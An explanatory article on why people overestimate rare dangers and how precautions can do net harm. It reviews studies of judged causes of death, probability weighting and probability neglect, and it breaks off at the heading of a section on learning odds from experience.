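# Overestimated Rare Dangers and the Harms of Precaution

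## What it means to overestimate a rare danger

A rare danger is a harm with a low probability for each person or period exposed to it, such as a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from a medicine. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge such dangers, and economists and legal scholars have joined them in studying how people and governments respond. Researchers have repeatedly argued that people often think a rare danger is many times more likely than it is, and that the precautions they take can hurt more people than the danger would have. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that fear leads people to exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures, and that "the result is damaging overreactions to risks".

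Their most dramatic example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The reactor leaked coolant and some cancer-causing material, and a presidential commission expected less than one case of cancer to result. Yet according to Zeckhauser and Sunstein, the accident ended the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years, and the coal and oil plants built instead surely caused far more illness through air pollution alone.

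That story contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- People believed the danger to be much greater than it was.
- The belief drove the precaution.
- The precaution did more harm than it prevented.

Comparing a survey of people's beliefs in 1979 with the commission's figure could settle whether they misjudged the danger. It could not show that fear stopped the reactors, since utilities might have lost interest in them because of cost. Showing net harm would also require comparing the deaths from coal smoke with the harm from accidents that additional reactors might have had. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give a number only for the expected cancers.

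Believing that a danger is greater can make people less willing to take precautions against it. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a paper on China's zero-COVID policy, reports that Akesson and colleagues found this effect early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who believed the virus to be more infectious were less willing to take preventive measures. The likely reason is fatalism, since someone who thinks infection is unavoidable sees little point in wearing a mask.

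### Belief and decision weight

People can also take heavy precautions without any false belief. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Nicholas Barberis distinguishes judging how likely an event is from making a choice based on that judgment. An event with a true probability of 0.001 might seem to have a probability of 0.002, and then count for more than 0.002 in the choice. How much a probability counts in a choice is its decision weight, and economists call the distortion at this step probability weighting. Many people prefer a 0.001 chance of winning $5,000 to a certain $5, and also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. When an experimenter has told them the odds, a false belief about those odds cannot explain either choice.

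The distinction matters because, as Barberis puts it, overestimation is a mistake, while it is less clear that overweighting is one. Someone who knows that the chance of a harm is one in a million and still pays to eliminate it has made no factual error. A homeowner who buys insurance with a low deductible may overestimate the chance of a claim, or may know the chance and weigh it heavily. Only data on the homeowner's beliefs would distinguish the two, and Barberis says such data are hard to get. Zeckhauser and Sunstein attribute much of the overreaction to what they call probability neglect, in which people may have an accurate estimate but give it little attention once they are frightened. So people's avoidance of something does not by itself show that they overestimate the danger.

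People can overestimate a rare event when asked about it and still underweight it when they choose. Barron and Yechiam (2009) found this in three laboratory experiments and a field study, reported in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. In the earlier research reviewed by Marchiori, Di Guida and Erev (2015), people overestimated rare events in some studies of judgment and underestimated them in others. They overweighted rare events in one-off choices with stated odds, but underweighted them in repeated choices where they learned from experience.

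Some rare dangers provoke much stronger avoidance than others. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) uses the term dread risk for a low-probability event that kills many people at once, which people tend to react to with avoidance. By contrast, preventable medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and few people stayed away from hospitals because of them. Gigerenzer considers several explanations, including an evolved fear of losing many members of a small band at once, ignorance of the figures, and lack of control, but none seems sufficient to him alone. Car passengers, for example, also have little control but typically feel little fear.

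The word "dread" comes from a 1978 study of technological risks by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with Americans recruited online. Some participants rated the risk of death from each of 30 activities and technologies, and all participants scored the 30 on nine scales, such as how far skill can protect a person and whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The ranking of perceived risks had barely changed in almost 40 years, but dread now had more influence on it than in the original study. Nuclear power got an average risk rating of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure many more people every year. But a participant may rate nuclear power high because of how bad an accident could be, while knowing that accidents are rare, so these ratings shouldn't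 be read as probabilities.

### The benchmark

A person overestimates a danger when they believe the harm is more likely than its recorded frequency or, where records are limited, than the best estimate of that frequency. The overestimation factor is the believed probability divided by the best available estimate of the true probability. Someone who believes a one-in-a-million danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening has an overestimation factor of 100.

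A person who believes a one-in-a-million danger has a 0.01% chance of happening overestimates it a hundredfold, but the absolute error is only 99 in a million. A person who puts a 10% chance at 20% overestimates it only twofold, but the absolute error is about a thousand times larger. Very large factors are possible only for small probabilities, because no probability can exceed 100%. Nobody can overestimate a 50% chance more than twofold, for example. Some of the contrast between rare and common dangers is therefore arithmetic, not psychological. Which measure matters depends on who is deciding. For one traveler, an error of 99 in a million may not be worth a detour. A government that makes the same error about the risk of death for 100 million people expects 9,900 deaths that will not happen, and may spend accordingly.

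Some benchmarks are reliable, such as those for road deaths, which governments count, but others are uncertain. To judge whether a chemical causes cancer, toxicologists may give very high doses to a few hundred mice, then extrapolate to lower doses and to people. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that one researcher may estimate a risk of one in a million where another estimates a risk 100 times as high. Someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000 is then overestimating it tenfold by the first estimate and underestimating it tenfold by the second. An official figure can also be high by design, if each step of the calculation uses a cautious assumption.

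Benchmarks also change over time. In early March 2021 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, reported 22 cases of blood clots among 3 million people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, a rate no higher than in the general population. On March 16 the German authorities, who looked only at a severe clot in the veins of the brain, reported seven cases among 1.6 million, significantly more than normal. Both reports could be right, because a rise in a very rare kind of clot may not show up in a count of all clots. By April 7 the European agency had concluded that unusual clots with low blood platelets should be listed as very rare side effects. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) trace this sequence in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* and call the danger in its early stage an uncertain risk, meaning that there is some association but nobody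 yet knows how large the risk is or whether the vaccine causes the harm.

It is fair to judge a decision by what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it, because a regulator in mid-March could not have seen the evidence from April. Most of us find that test hard to apply. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants, this time asking 692 people to rate decisions in medical scenarios. People again rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well. Acting before the evidence is complete may be reasonable, and the precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proven it.

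A false alarm is a precaution against a danger that proves absent or much smaller than believed. It need not be an error, since people who correctly estimate a 10% chance of disaster and guard against it will see nothing happen nine times out of ten. The opposite is a missed danger, a real danger that people did too little about or acted on too late. Barberis gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, which most people seem to have thought highly improbable beforehand, perhaps because they could not recall similar conditions leading quickly to a crash.

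Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede that hindsight is a problem for their thesis. Discussing the precautions that followed the anthrax letters of October 2001, they allow that "maybe we just got lucky" and no larger plot existed. They propose looking for a pattern across dozens of cases, which is sensible but works only if whoever chooses the cases does not pick them because the alarms came to nothing.

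### Countervailing harm

Countervailing harm is harm that a precaution causes, including by delaying or preventing benefits. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, borrows the idea from medicine, where doctors have long had to consider injuries caused by treatment. One study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State found such injuries in 3.7% of stays. Wiener calls the danger a regulator tries to reduce the "target risk" and the dangers the intervention adds "countervailing risks."

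The harm from a precaution often comes from the substitute. A ban on one pesticide may lead farmers to use another that is just as hazardous, and a person afraid of flying may drive. The amount of harm depends on what people do instead. After bombs on four Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but Gigerenzer reports that highway traffic and fatal crashes also fell.

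A precaution can also remove something that was protecting people. Chlorine in drinking water may carry some cancer risk, but a town that cuts back on it makes waterborne disease more likely, and one analysis concluded that the harm from disease would probably outweigh any reduction in cancer. Esty describes this case in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of *Risk vs. Risk*, the 1995 book that Wiener edited with John Graham. Delay also counts as a lost benefit. Pugh and colleagues point out that each week without a vaccine in a pandemic is a week at higher risk of death.

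Precautions can also have direct side effects. Wiener cites a 1997 US government count in which passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The airbags saved more people than they killed, but the children who died were not the people saved, which Graham and Wiener call a risk transfer. Esty thinks their most powerful explanation for bad tradeoffs is that regulators often ignore countervailing risks, especially those that fall outside their mandate or on people with no voice in the decision.

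The harm that precaution does through lost trust is the hardest to measure. When a government suspends a vaccine, people may conclude that it is unsafe even if the investigation clears it, and they may refuse other vaccines too. Pugh and colleagues mention press reports of canceled appointments in Britain after other European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. They also take seriously the argument that visible caution reassures people, and they treat the question as empirical.

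Precaution can still be worthwhile in general. Wiener thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm, but admits that this is difficult to test. Wiener also warns that some claims of countervailing risk are exaggerated too. For example, a worker cleaning up a toxic site may die in an accident, but the same worker would have faced some danger in another job, so the cleanup adds only the difference between the two risks.

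### When a precaution does net harm

Wiener's aim for policy is to make the reduction in the target risk, minus the risk that the intervention adds, as large as possible. A little algebra shows how overestimation gets in the way. Let *p* be the true probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution then prevents an expected loss of *p·r·L*. Let *C* be the countervailing harm, in the same units. (If the precaution also calms people, that is a benefit to subtract from *C*. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think mounted police do more for public calm than squad cars.) The precaution does net harm if *C* is larger than *p·r·L*. But people who overestimate the probability by a factor *k* expect it to prevent *k·p·r·L*, and to them it looks worthwhile as long as *C* is smaller than that. They choose a harmful precaution, believing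 it helpful, when

*p·r·L < C < k·p·r·L*

In an invented example, a danger kills 1 person in 100,000, but people believe it kills 10, so *k* is 10. A precaution removes the danger entirely but kills 3 people in 100,000. If a million people take it, they expect it to prevent 100 deaths and cause 30, but it prevents only 10 and still causes 30.

The result depends on the size of *C*. If the precaution killed only 1 in 200,000, it would cause 5 deaths and prevent 10, so it would be worth taking despite the tenfold error. If it killed 20 in 100,000, even people who overestimated the danger would refuse it. The benchmark matters just as much. If better data later put the true risk at 4 in 100,000, the precaution would prevent 40 deaths and cause 30, so it would have been the right choice even though people overestimated the danger by a factor of 2.5.

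It is easy to forget *r*, the proportion of the risk that a precaution removes. Pugh and colleagues use a deliberately extreme hypothetical in which a disease has a 40% chance of killing a person and a vaccine has a 30% risk of a fatal side effect. Although the vaccine's risk is smaller, it is worth taking only if it is more than 75% effective, because it must cut the 40% risk by more than 30 percentage points.

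The inequality assumes that people estimate *C* correctly. If they overlook it, they will choose harmful precautions even if their beliefs about the danger are accurate, so net harm alone does not prove overestimation. A heavy decision weight can have the same effect as a large *k*.

When *k* is below 1, the trap reverses, and people turn down a precaution that would have helped them. Suppose the hypothetical danger kills 10 in 100,000 people but they believe it kills 1, and the precaution still kills 3. They will refuse the precaution, and among a million people, 100 will die instead of 30.

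## The 1978 study of judged causes of death and later attempts to repeat it

Much of the evidence that people exaggerate rare dangers goes back to *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers chose 41 causes of death for which the United States kept yearly statistics, from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. A few were broad totals, such as all accidents. The researchers asked people in Oregon how often each cause killed and compared the answers with official death counts, though they suspected that these counts missed some suicides.

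### The experiments

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group whose members the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town, compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. On average, 71% of students and 77% of League members picked the right cause. They were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but the students rated tornadoes as deadlier than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people. Only 20% of students chose stroke over all accidents combined, although stroke killed 85% more people, and on average they judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as stroke. Both groups were worse at estimating how many times more likely a cause was. The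 median student's answers were off by an average factor of 22.5, and the median League member's by 17.6.

When someone gets a ratio wrong, it is hard to tell which of the two causes they have misjudged. So the researchers asked another 74 people, recruited through the campus newspaper, to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause directly. Each person got one true figure to start from. Forty learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and 34 learned that electrocution killed 1,000. The researchers dropped four people with extreme answers and averaged the rest using the geometric mean, which a few huge guesses distort less than they distort an ordinary average. These are ten of the results from Lichtenstein and colleagues:

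| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, given the car figure | Average estimate, given the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by vitamins | 1 | 237 | 44 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Syphilis | 410 | 717 | 338 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
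| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People who had seen the car figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The researchers thought this might be anchoring, in which people start from a number they have in mind and do not move far enough away from it. One group overestimated deaths from botulism by a factor of about 190, and the other by a factor of 44. One group overestimated deaths from syphilis, while the other underestimated them. Both groups greatly overestimated botulism, but the size of the factor depended on the starting figure. A factor quoted from such a survey is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what number the respondents saw first.

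### Two different errors

The table contains two errors that are easy to confuse. The first, which Lichtenstein and colleagues call the primary bias, depends only on how common a cause is. People overestimated small numbers of deaths and underestimated large ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the group given the car figure estimated only 68 times as many. Overestimation gave way to underestimation at about 800 deaths a year in that group and at around 250 in the other. In absolute terms, the errors were far larger for common causes. The first group overestimated botulism deaths by 377 but underestimated heart disease deaths by 712,000.

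The other error, which the researchers call the secondary bias, was giving very different estimates for causes that killed about equally often. Tornadoes and lightning each killed roughly 100 people a year, but the group given the car figure put tornadoes at 688 and lightning at 128. Fire and drowning each killed about 7,400, and the same group put fire at 3,814 and drowning at 1,989. To measure this error, the researchers fitted a curve to all the answers and measured how far each cause lay above or below it. The two groups agreed closely on which causes lay above or below the curve, with a correlation of 0.91, so the differences were not just random guessing.

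Lichtenstein and colleagues list homicide among the most overestimated causes of death, yet people's estimate was less than half the true number. It was an overestimate only relative to the curve, at about twice what the curve predicted for a cause that common. A reader who learns only that "people overestimate homicide" will probably think the estimate was above the true number.

### Memory and the news

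The researchers' main explanation for the secondary bias was the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. People who use this shortcut judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. This often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it leads to errors when examples are memorable for another reason, such as a dramatic news story.

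To test this, the researchers counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper from 1975. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides and gave them 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer, while tornadoes were the eighth most frequently reported cause. The researchers also had staff at a research institute estimate how many people each cause killed in a typical fatal episode. In the direct estimates, causes tended to lie further above the curve if the newspaper reported more deaths from them or if they killed many people at once. Of the eight measures tested, only these two helped predict the errors in both groups.

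This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of correlations across 40 causes and one newspaper. In the paired comparisons, the useful predictors were instead people's ratings of how often they had heard of deaths from a cause, whether they knew anyone who had died of it, and how likely it was to kill someone who had it. The last predictor suggests another possible mistake. Asthma kills few of the people who have it, but so many people have it that the deaths add up, and respondents may have considered only the first fact.

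The researchers also tried to correct the bias. They told some participants that publicity and memorable examples mislead people, showed them earlier answers that were badly wrong, and asked for better ones. On average, 53.8% of these participants improved on an earlier answer, compared with 52.4% of those who weren't told this. This result doesn't support the availability explanation, but it doesn't refute it, because people may be unable to correct a bias even when they know about it.

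Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that their students' youth was another source of error, unrelated to journalism. The students would have known fewer people who had died of stroke or diabetes and more who had died in accidents.

### Pachur's reanalysis

The idea that dramatic news makes people overestimate dramatic deaths became standard in textbooks and popular books. But Lichtenstein and colleagues had never formally tested whether their respondents misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. The psychologist Thorsten Pachur ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024) and also searched for studies that had repeated the experiment. Among 816 articles, he found only two with both frequency estimates and a measure of media coverage for most of the same causes. One had 45 participants in Germany and the other 85 in Switzerland.

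Pachur classified 22 of the causes as dramatic, including tornadoes, homicide and cancer, and 17 as undramatic, using descriptions from the original research. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic each cause seemed. Pachur then ranked the causes in each dataset by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates. Relative to the other causes, the media over-represent a cause that ranks higher in coverage than in actual deaths, and people overestimate a cause that ranks higher in their estimates than in actual deaths.

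Pachur measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 here means that the data are ten times as probable under a model in which drama makes a difference as under one in which it makes none. A factor of 0.1 means the reverse, and Pachur treats anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive. For media coverage, the factor across the three datasets was about 2,430, which is very strong evidence that the media over-represent dramatic deaths. (The German data alone gave weak evidence with the two-way classification, but very strong evidence with the drama ratings.)

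People's estimates did not follow the same pattern. The 1978 data gave a Bayes factor of 8.2, which is moderate evidence that people overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. But the German and Swiss data each gave about 0.22, and the three datasets together gave 0.14, which means the combined data were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference.

More recent counts also show a large distortion in the news. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that doctoral candidate Calvin Isch searched 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020 and found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Our World in Data found that heart disease and cancer caused 56% of American deaths but received 7% of the coverage. So if people's estimates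 are not distorted in the same way, more balanced news coverage is not the reason.

Deaths in people's own circles seem to affect their judgments more than media coverage does. In all three datasets, people tended to rank a cause as more common when they could recall more deaths from it among people they knew. The Bayes factor for this link was about 120, compared with 0.17 for a link with media coverage. Pachur concludes that people use examples from memory, consistent with the availability heuristic, but may discount those they know only from the news.

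Pachur also looked at eight datasets that had estimates of deaths but no measure of media coverage. When all 11 datasets were combined, the Bayes factors were 0.40 using the classification and 0.67 using the ratings, both inconclusive. With the ratings, there was a small effect in the direction that Lichtenstein and colleagues had reported. These results suggest that no reliable effect has appeared outside the 1978 data and that any real effect is probably small. The Technical University of Munich announced Pachur's result under a much stronger title, *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024). That title could also mislead, because people may overestimate tornado deaths several times over for reasons unrelated to drama.

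The reanalysis undermines the popular explanation of the secondary bias, that drama and news coverage make people overestimate some causes relative to others. It is not evidence against the primary bias, because Pachur used ranks, which show no error if people's estimates are too close to the middle but in the right order. The reanalysis also provides little evidence about dread risk, since news coverage might make people more afraid of something without changing how common they think it is.

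### Shrinkage towards the middle

There is an explanation of the primary bias that needs neither fear nor newspapers. Suppose people's estimates follow this rule:

*judged deaths = 1,000 × (true deaths / 1,000)^0.5*

People then judge that a cause killing 10 people a year kills 100, that one killing 1,000 kills 1,000, and that one killing 100,000 kills 10,000. The formula does not include how frightening a cause is, yet under it people overestimate rarer causes by a larger factor, which is 10 for a cause that kills 10 people and about 32 for a cause that kills one.

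People might answer like this because they are uncertain. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, give the example of someone who comes across three exceptionally tall trees of an unfamiliar species. The whole species may be that tall, or these three may be unusual, so a sensible guess is that the species is taller than most but not as tall as those three. Someone with only a vague idea that botulism is very rare may similarly move their estimate towards a more typical number of deaths. This reduces the average error over many guesses, but it makes people overestimate the smallest numbers and underestimate the largest.

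Careless answers can have the same effect. *Cognitive uncertainty*, a paper on how people make economic decisions, points out that random noise often generates systematic bias. For example, a survey might ask about something that is true of 1% of people. If nine in ten respondents answer correctly and the rest pick a random number between 0% and 100%, averaging 50%, the average answer is 5.9%, almost six times too high. If the true figure were 99%, the average would be too low, at 94.1%, even though no respondent is biased towards high or low numbers in either case.

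The 1978 results fit this account quite well. Vitamin poisoning is not widely feared, but people who had seen the figure for car deaths estimated that it killed 237 people a year, when it killed one. They also estimated 171 deaths from whooping cough, which killed 15. To test whether people were simply reluctant to use very large numbers, Lichtenstein and colleagues had other students compare pairs of English words and pairs of occupations. If estimated ratios grow in step with true ones, the slope of the line relating them on a logarithmic scale is 1. The slope was 1.03 for words, 0.84 for occupations, and about 0.57 for the students who compared causes of death. The researchers noted that people meet far more examples of words than of occupations, and even fewer examples of death. The slopes are therefore in the order one would expect if answers shrink more when people know less. The League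 members, who were better informed than the students, also had a steeper slope for causes of death, at 0.70.

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that anchoring could also flatten the estimates, and so could availability, if people recall a similar number of examples for rare and common causes. These explanations overlap, and none requires people to be afraid. But simple shrinkage cannot explain why people gave such different estimates for tornadoes and lightning, which killed almost the same number of people.

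### Estimates of population shares

The same pattern appears when people estimate how large a share of the population belongs to some group. Landy and colleagues modeled these estimates in terms of odds, which compare the people in a group with the people outside it. A group that makes up 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. Their model can be written as:

*judged odds = (true odds)^γ × (typical odds)^(1−γ)*

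Here γ is the weight a person gives to their information about this particular group, and the rest goes to their idea of a typical group. If γ is 1, they report the information unchanged. If γ is 0.5 and they think a typical group is half the population, they estimate a group of 1% at about 9% and a group of 99% at about 91%. So someone who has accurate information but isn't sure of it can give an estimate about nine times the true figure.

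Some actual estimates are higher still. In a 2022 YouGov survey, Americans estimated on average that Muslims and Native Americans each made up 27% of the population, when each group was about 1%. A weight of about 0.22 would produce that estimate. The same weight predicts 30% for Jewish Americans, which matches the survey average, and 39% for Black Americans, close to the average of 41%. It is less accurate for Asian Americans, predicting 35% when the average was 29%. Ordinary averages also exaggerate what a typical person believes about a small group, because a few respondents can guess far too high but nobody can guess below zero.

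Many researchers had attributed such errors to fear, arguing that people who feel threatened by immigrants or Muslims overestimate their numbers. Landy and colleagues tested their alternative on two large surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the shares of immigrants, Christians, people over 65 and several other groups. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated what share of the population was foreign-born. In the first survey, 95 of 98 average estimates were too high for small groups or too low for large ones. Estimates typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but from the model's predictions by only 6.

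Respondents in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants in the population, in some cases eightfold. Yet in most countries their estimates were lower than the model predicted for a group of that size. If fear of immigrants had inflated these estimates, they should have been higher than those for other groups of similar size.

This does not rule out fear as an explanation. Landy and colleagues fitted their curve to the same answers it was meant to explain, so it would still fit if fear had inflated the estimates for all small groups about equally. But fear would then have to affect estimates of groups that people are unlikely to fear, such as left-handed people, for whom The Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, notes a similar error. People who feel more threatened by minorities do give higher estimates of their size, but Landy and colleagues point out that those people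 might also be less certain about the numbers.

Newer surveys have repeated the basic result, including a 2025 YouGov experiment in which 3,906 Americans greatly overestimated the size of small groups. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) applied the uncertainty account to Americans' estimates of the size of several racial, religious and immigrant groups. News consumption doesn't seem to be the main cause here either. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure in the overestimation of racial diversity in the U.S.* (2026) reports that people who followed the news more often were less likely to overestimate the share of people of color, although frequent social media users may overestimate it more. These are correlations, and better-informed people may choose to read more news.

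Uncertainty is probably not the whole explanation. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people notice and remember rare things more, so small groups seem larger even before they are asked to estimate them. In their experiments, participants estimated the shares of Black and White faces in displays. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. Shrinkage towards 50% cannot push an estimate past 50%, so something else must have raised it. When either group made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated the share of Black faces more than that of White faces.

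Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) disputed the second result in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*. They objected that it came from a single experiment, and pointed out that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar cite a later preregistered replication that found the same difference, but accept that shrinkage and attention probably both contribute. Neither explanation requires fear, though attention to rare things could well make a rare danger seem more common.

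To show that fear raises people's estimate of a danger, a survey therefore needs to compare that danger with an equally rare one that people do not fear. Many surveys lack this comparison. In Ipsos' *Why do you think fewer people die from disease but more die from other causes*, 16,000 people in 32 countries underestimated deaths from heart disease and cancer and greatly overestimated those from violence, car crashes and terrorism. Fear and headlines could explain this pattern, but shrinkage alone would also produce it, because the diseases were the common causes and the violent deaths were the rare ones.

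## Experiments on choices that involve small risks

Experimenters measure how much a small risk affects people's choices by either telling them the odds or letting them learn the odds by trial and error. The two methods often give opposite results.

### The probability weighting function

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. The best-known measurements of these weights come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which tested 25 graduate students in three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, and the student chose between it and a series of certain losses. The amount at which a student switched shows how bad the gamble seemed. The students received a flat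 fee, so they never lost any money.

A 1% chance of losing $400 has an expected loss of $4, but the median student thought it was as bad as losing $14 for certain. The students made cautious choices like this 80% of the time when the chance of a loss was 10% or less, but mostly preferred to gamble when it was 50% or more.

Tversky and Kahneman summarized the results for losses with this formula, in which *p* is the stated probability and *w(p)* is its decision weight:

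*w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)*

The exponent 0.69 is the median of the values they fitted to the individual students; for gains, the median was 0.61. For a 1% chance, *p*^0.69 is 0.0417 and (1 − *p*)^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum is 1.0348, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives a decision weight of 0.040, so a 1% chance counts about as much as a 4% chance would if people weighted probabilities accurately.

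Someone with this weighting would accept a sure loss of up to about four times the expected loss to avoid the risk, much like someone who overestimates the danger fourfold. But if the precaution's own harm is also a small risk, such as a rare side effect, they overweight that risk too, and the two distortions partly cancel.

The curve is steep near zero and flatter in the middle. Raising the chance of a loss from 0 to 1% adds 0.040 to its weight, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.006. This is one reason people will pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount.

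The experiment gives little support for applying the formula to a one-in-100,000 danger, which would get a weight about 35 times its probability. The lowest probability tested was 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman described the fit as reasonably good only between 5% and 95%. Even at 1%, they had just two gambles with losses. In one, students would accept a certain loss 3.5 times the expected loss to avoid the gamble, but in the other, a 1% chance of losing $200, only 1.5 times. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

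### Preference or miscalculation

The reason the curve bends also matters. A government might respect people's preference if they simply care a great deal about small chances of loss, but if they are struggling to work out what a gamble is worth, they might choose differently with help.

*Cognitive uncertainty*, by the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, supports the second view. They asked people to value gambles and then say how sure they were of their valuations. The less sure people were, the more they overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. Their answers shrank towards the middle, as people's estimates of deaths do.

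In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea compared how people value lotteries and riskless versions of them. If 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery pays the contents of one box chosen at random, while the riskless version pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50. People valued the riskless payments much as they valued the lotteries, with the same apparent overweighting of small probabilities, even though the riskless payments involved no chance. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk comes from the difficulty of the calculation.

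Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues objected in 2025 that three quarters of Oprea's participants had answered comprehension questions incorrectly. Someone who mistakes the riskless payment for a lottery will value it like one. Among participants who made no such errors, the two kinds of valuation differed, and prospect theory described the lottery choices better. The objection is serious, but it doesn't fully restore the older view, because excluding confused participants also excludes the people for whom complexity should matter most. Many people facing a real medical or financial risk are probably confused too.

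### Probability neglect

The formula gives a 1% chance the same weight whether the loss is $20 or a painful injury. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that emotion changes the weights. People preferred money to a more emotional prize, a kiss from a favorite film star, when the prize was certain, but they preferred the kiss when the chance of getting the prize was low.

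The two researchers also asked people to imagine an experiment in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people imagined that they might lose $20 instead. Some participants read that the chance of the bad outcome was 1% and others that it was 99%. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median prices:

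| Bad outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20 as to avoid a 1% chance, but only 1.4 times as much when the risk was a shock. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, but the median price was about $7.

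Sunstein attributes this to probability neglect, in which strong emotion draws people's attention to the outcome and away from odds they may know well. The availability heuristic, by contrast, leads people to misjudge the odds. If people's reactions hardly vary with the odds, their overreaction will be largest for the rarest dangers.

But the shock prices may have a less emotional explanation. Each participant saw only one probability, so nobody who read "1%" had a 99% chance to compare it with. Most people also don't know what avoiding a shock is worth, whereas the value of $20 is obvious. Because they are unsure, they might name a price of several dollars whether the chance is 1% or 99%. In experiments where the gambles involve shocks, people's choices can still fit a weighting curve close to the one for money, which would be impossible if they ignored the odds.

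Sunstein tested the idea by asking 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk, either one in a million or one in 100,000, from arsenic in drinking water. Half the students read only that the risk was of cancer, and the other half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain description, the average amount rose from $71 at the lower risk to $194 at the higher one. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241. The increase was proportionally smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

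The experiment gives better evidence that people respond too little to differences between small risks in general. Across all the students, a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the average payment. Students given the plain description were in effect paying $71 million per death prevented at the lower risk and $19 million at the higher one. Other researchers have found the same when people see several risks side by side. In one survey that Sunstein cites, more than 40% of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large difference in the chance of death.

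People's emotions can also be insensitive to probability when their choices are not. Sunstein describes an experiment in which people named the most they would pay for risky investments. The probability of a loss affected their prices but hardly affected how worried they felt. In other experiments, people waited through a countdown to a possible shock. Their physical reactions were stronger when they expected a stronger shock, but not when they expected a more probable one. Evidence of fear is therefore not enough to show that people will take excessive precautions. Sunstein also accepts that people pay more attention to probability when they notice what they must give up for a precaution, and cites a finding that frequent flyers would give up less money and time to reduce the risk of an air disaster.

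### Learning the odds from experience

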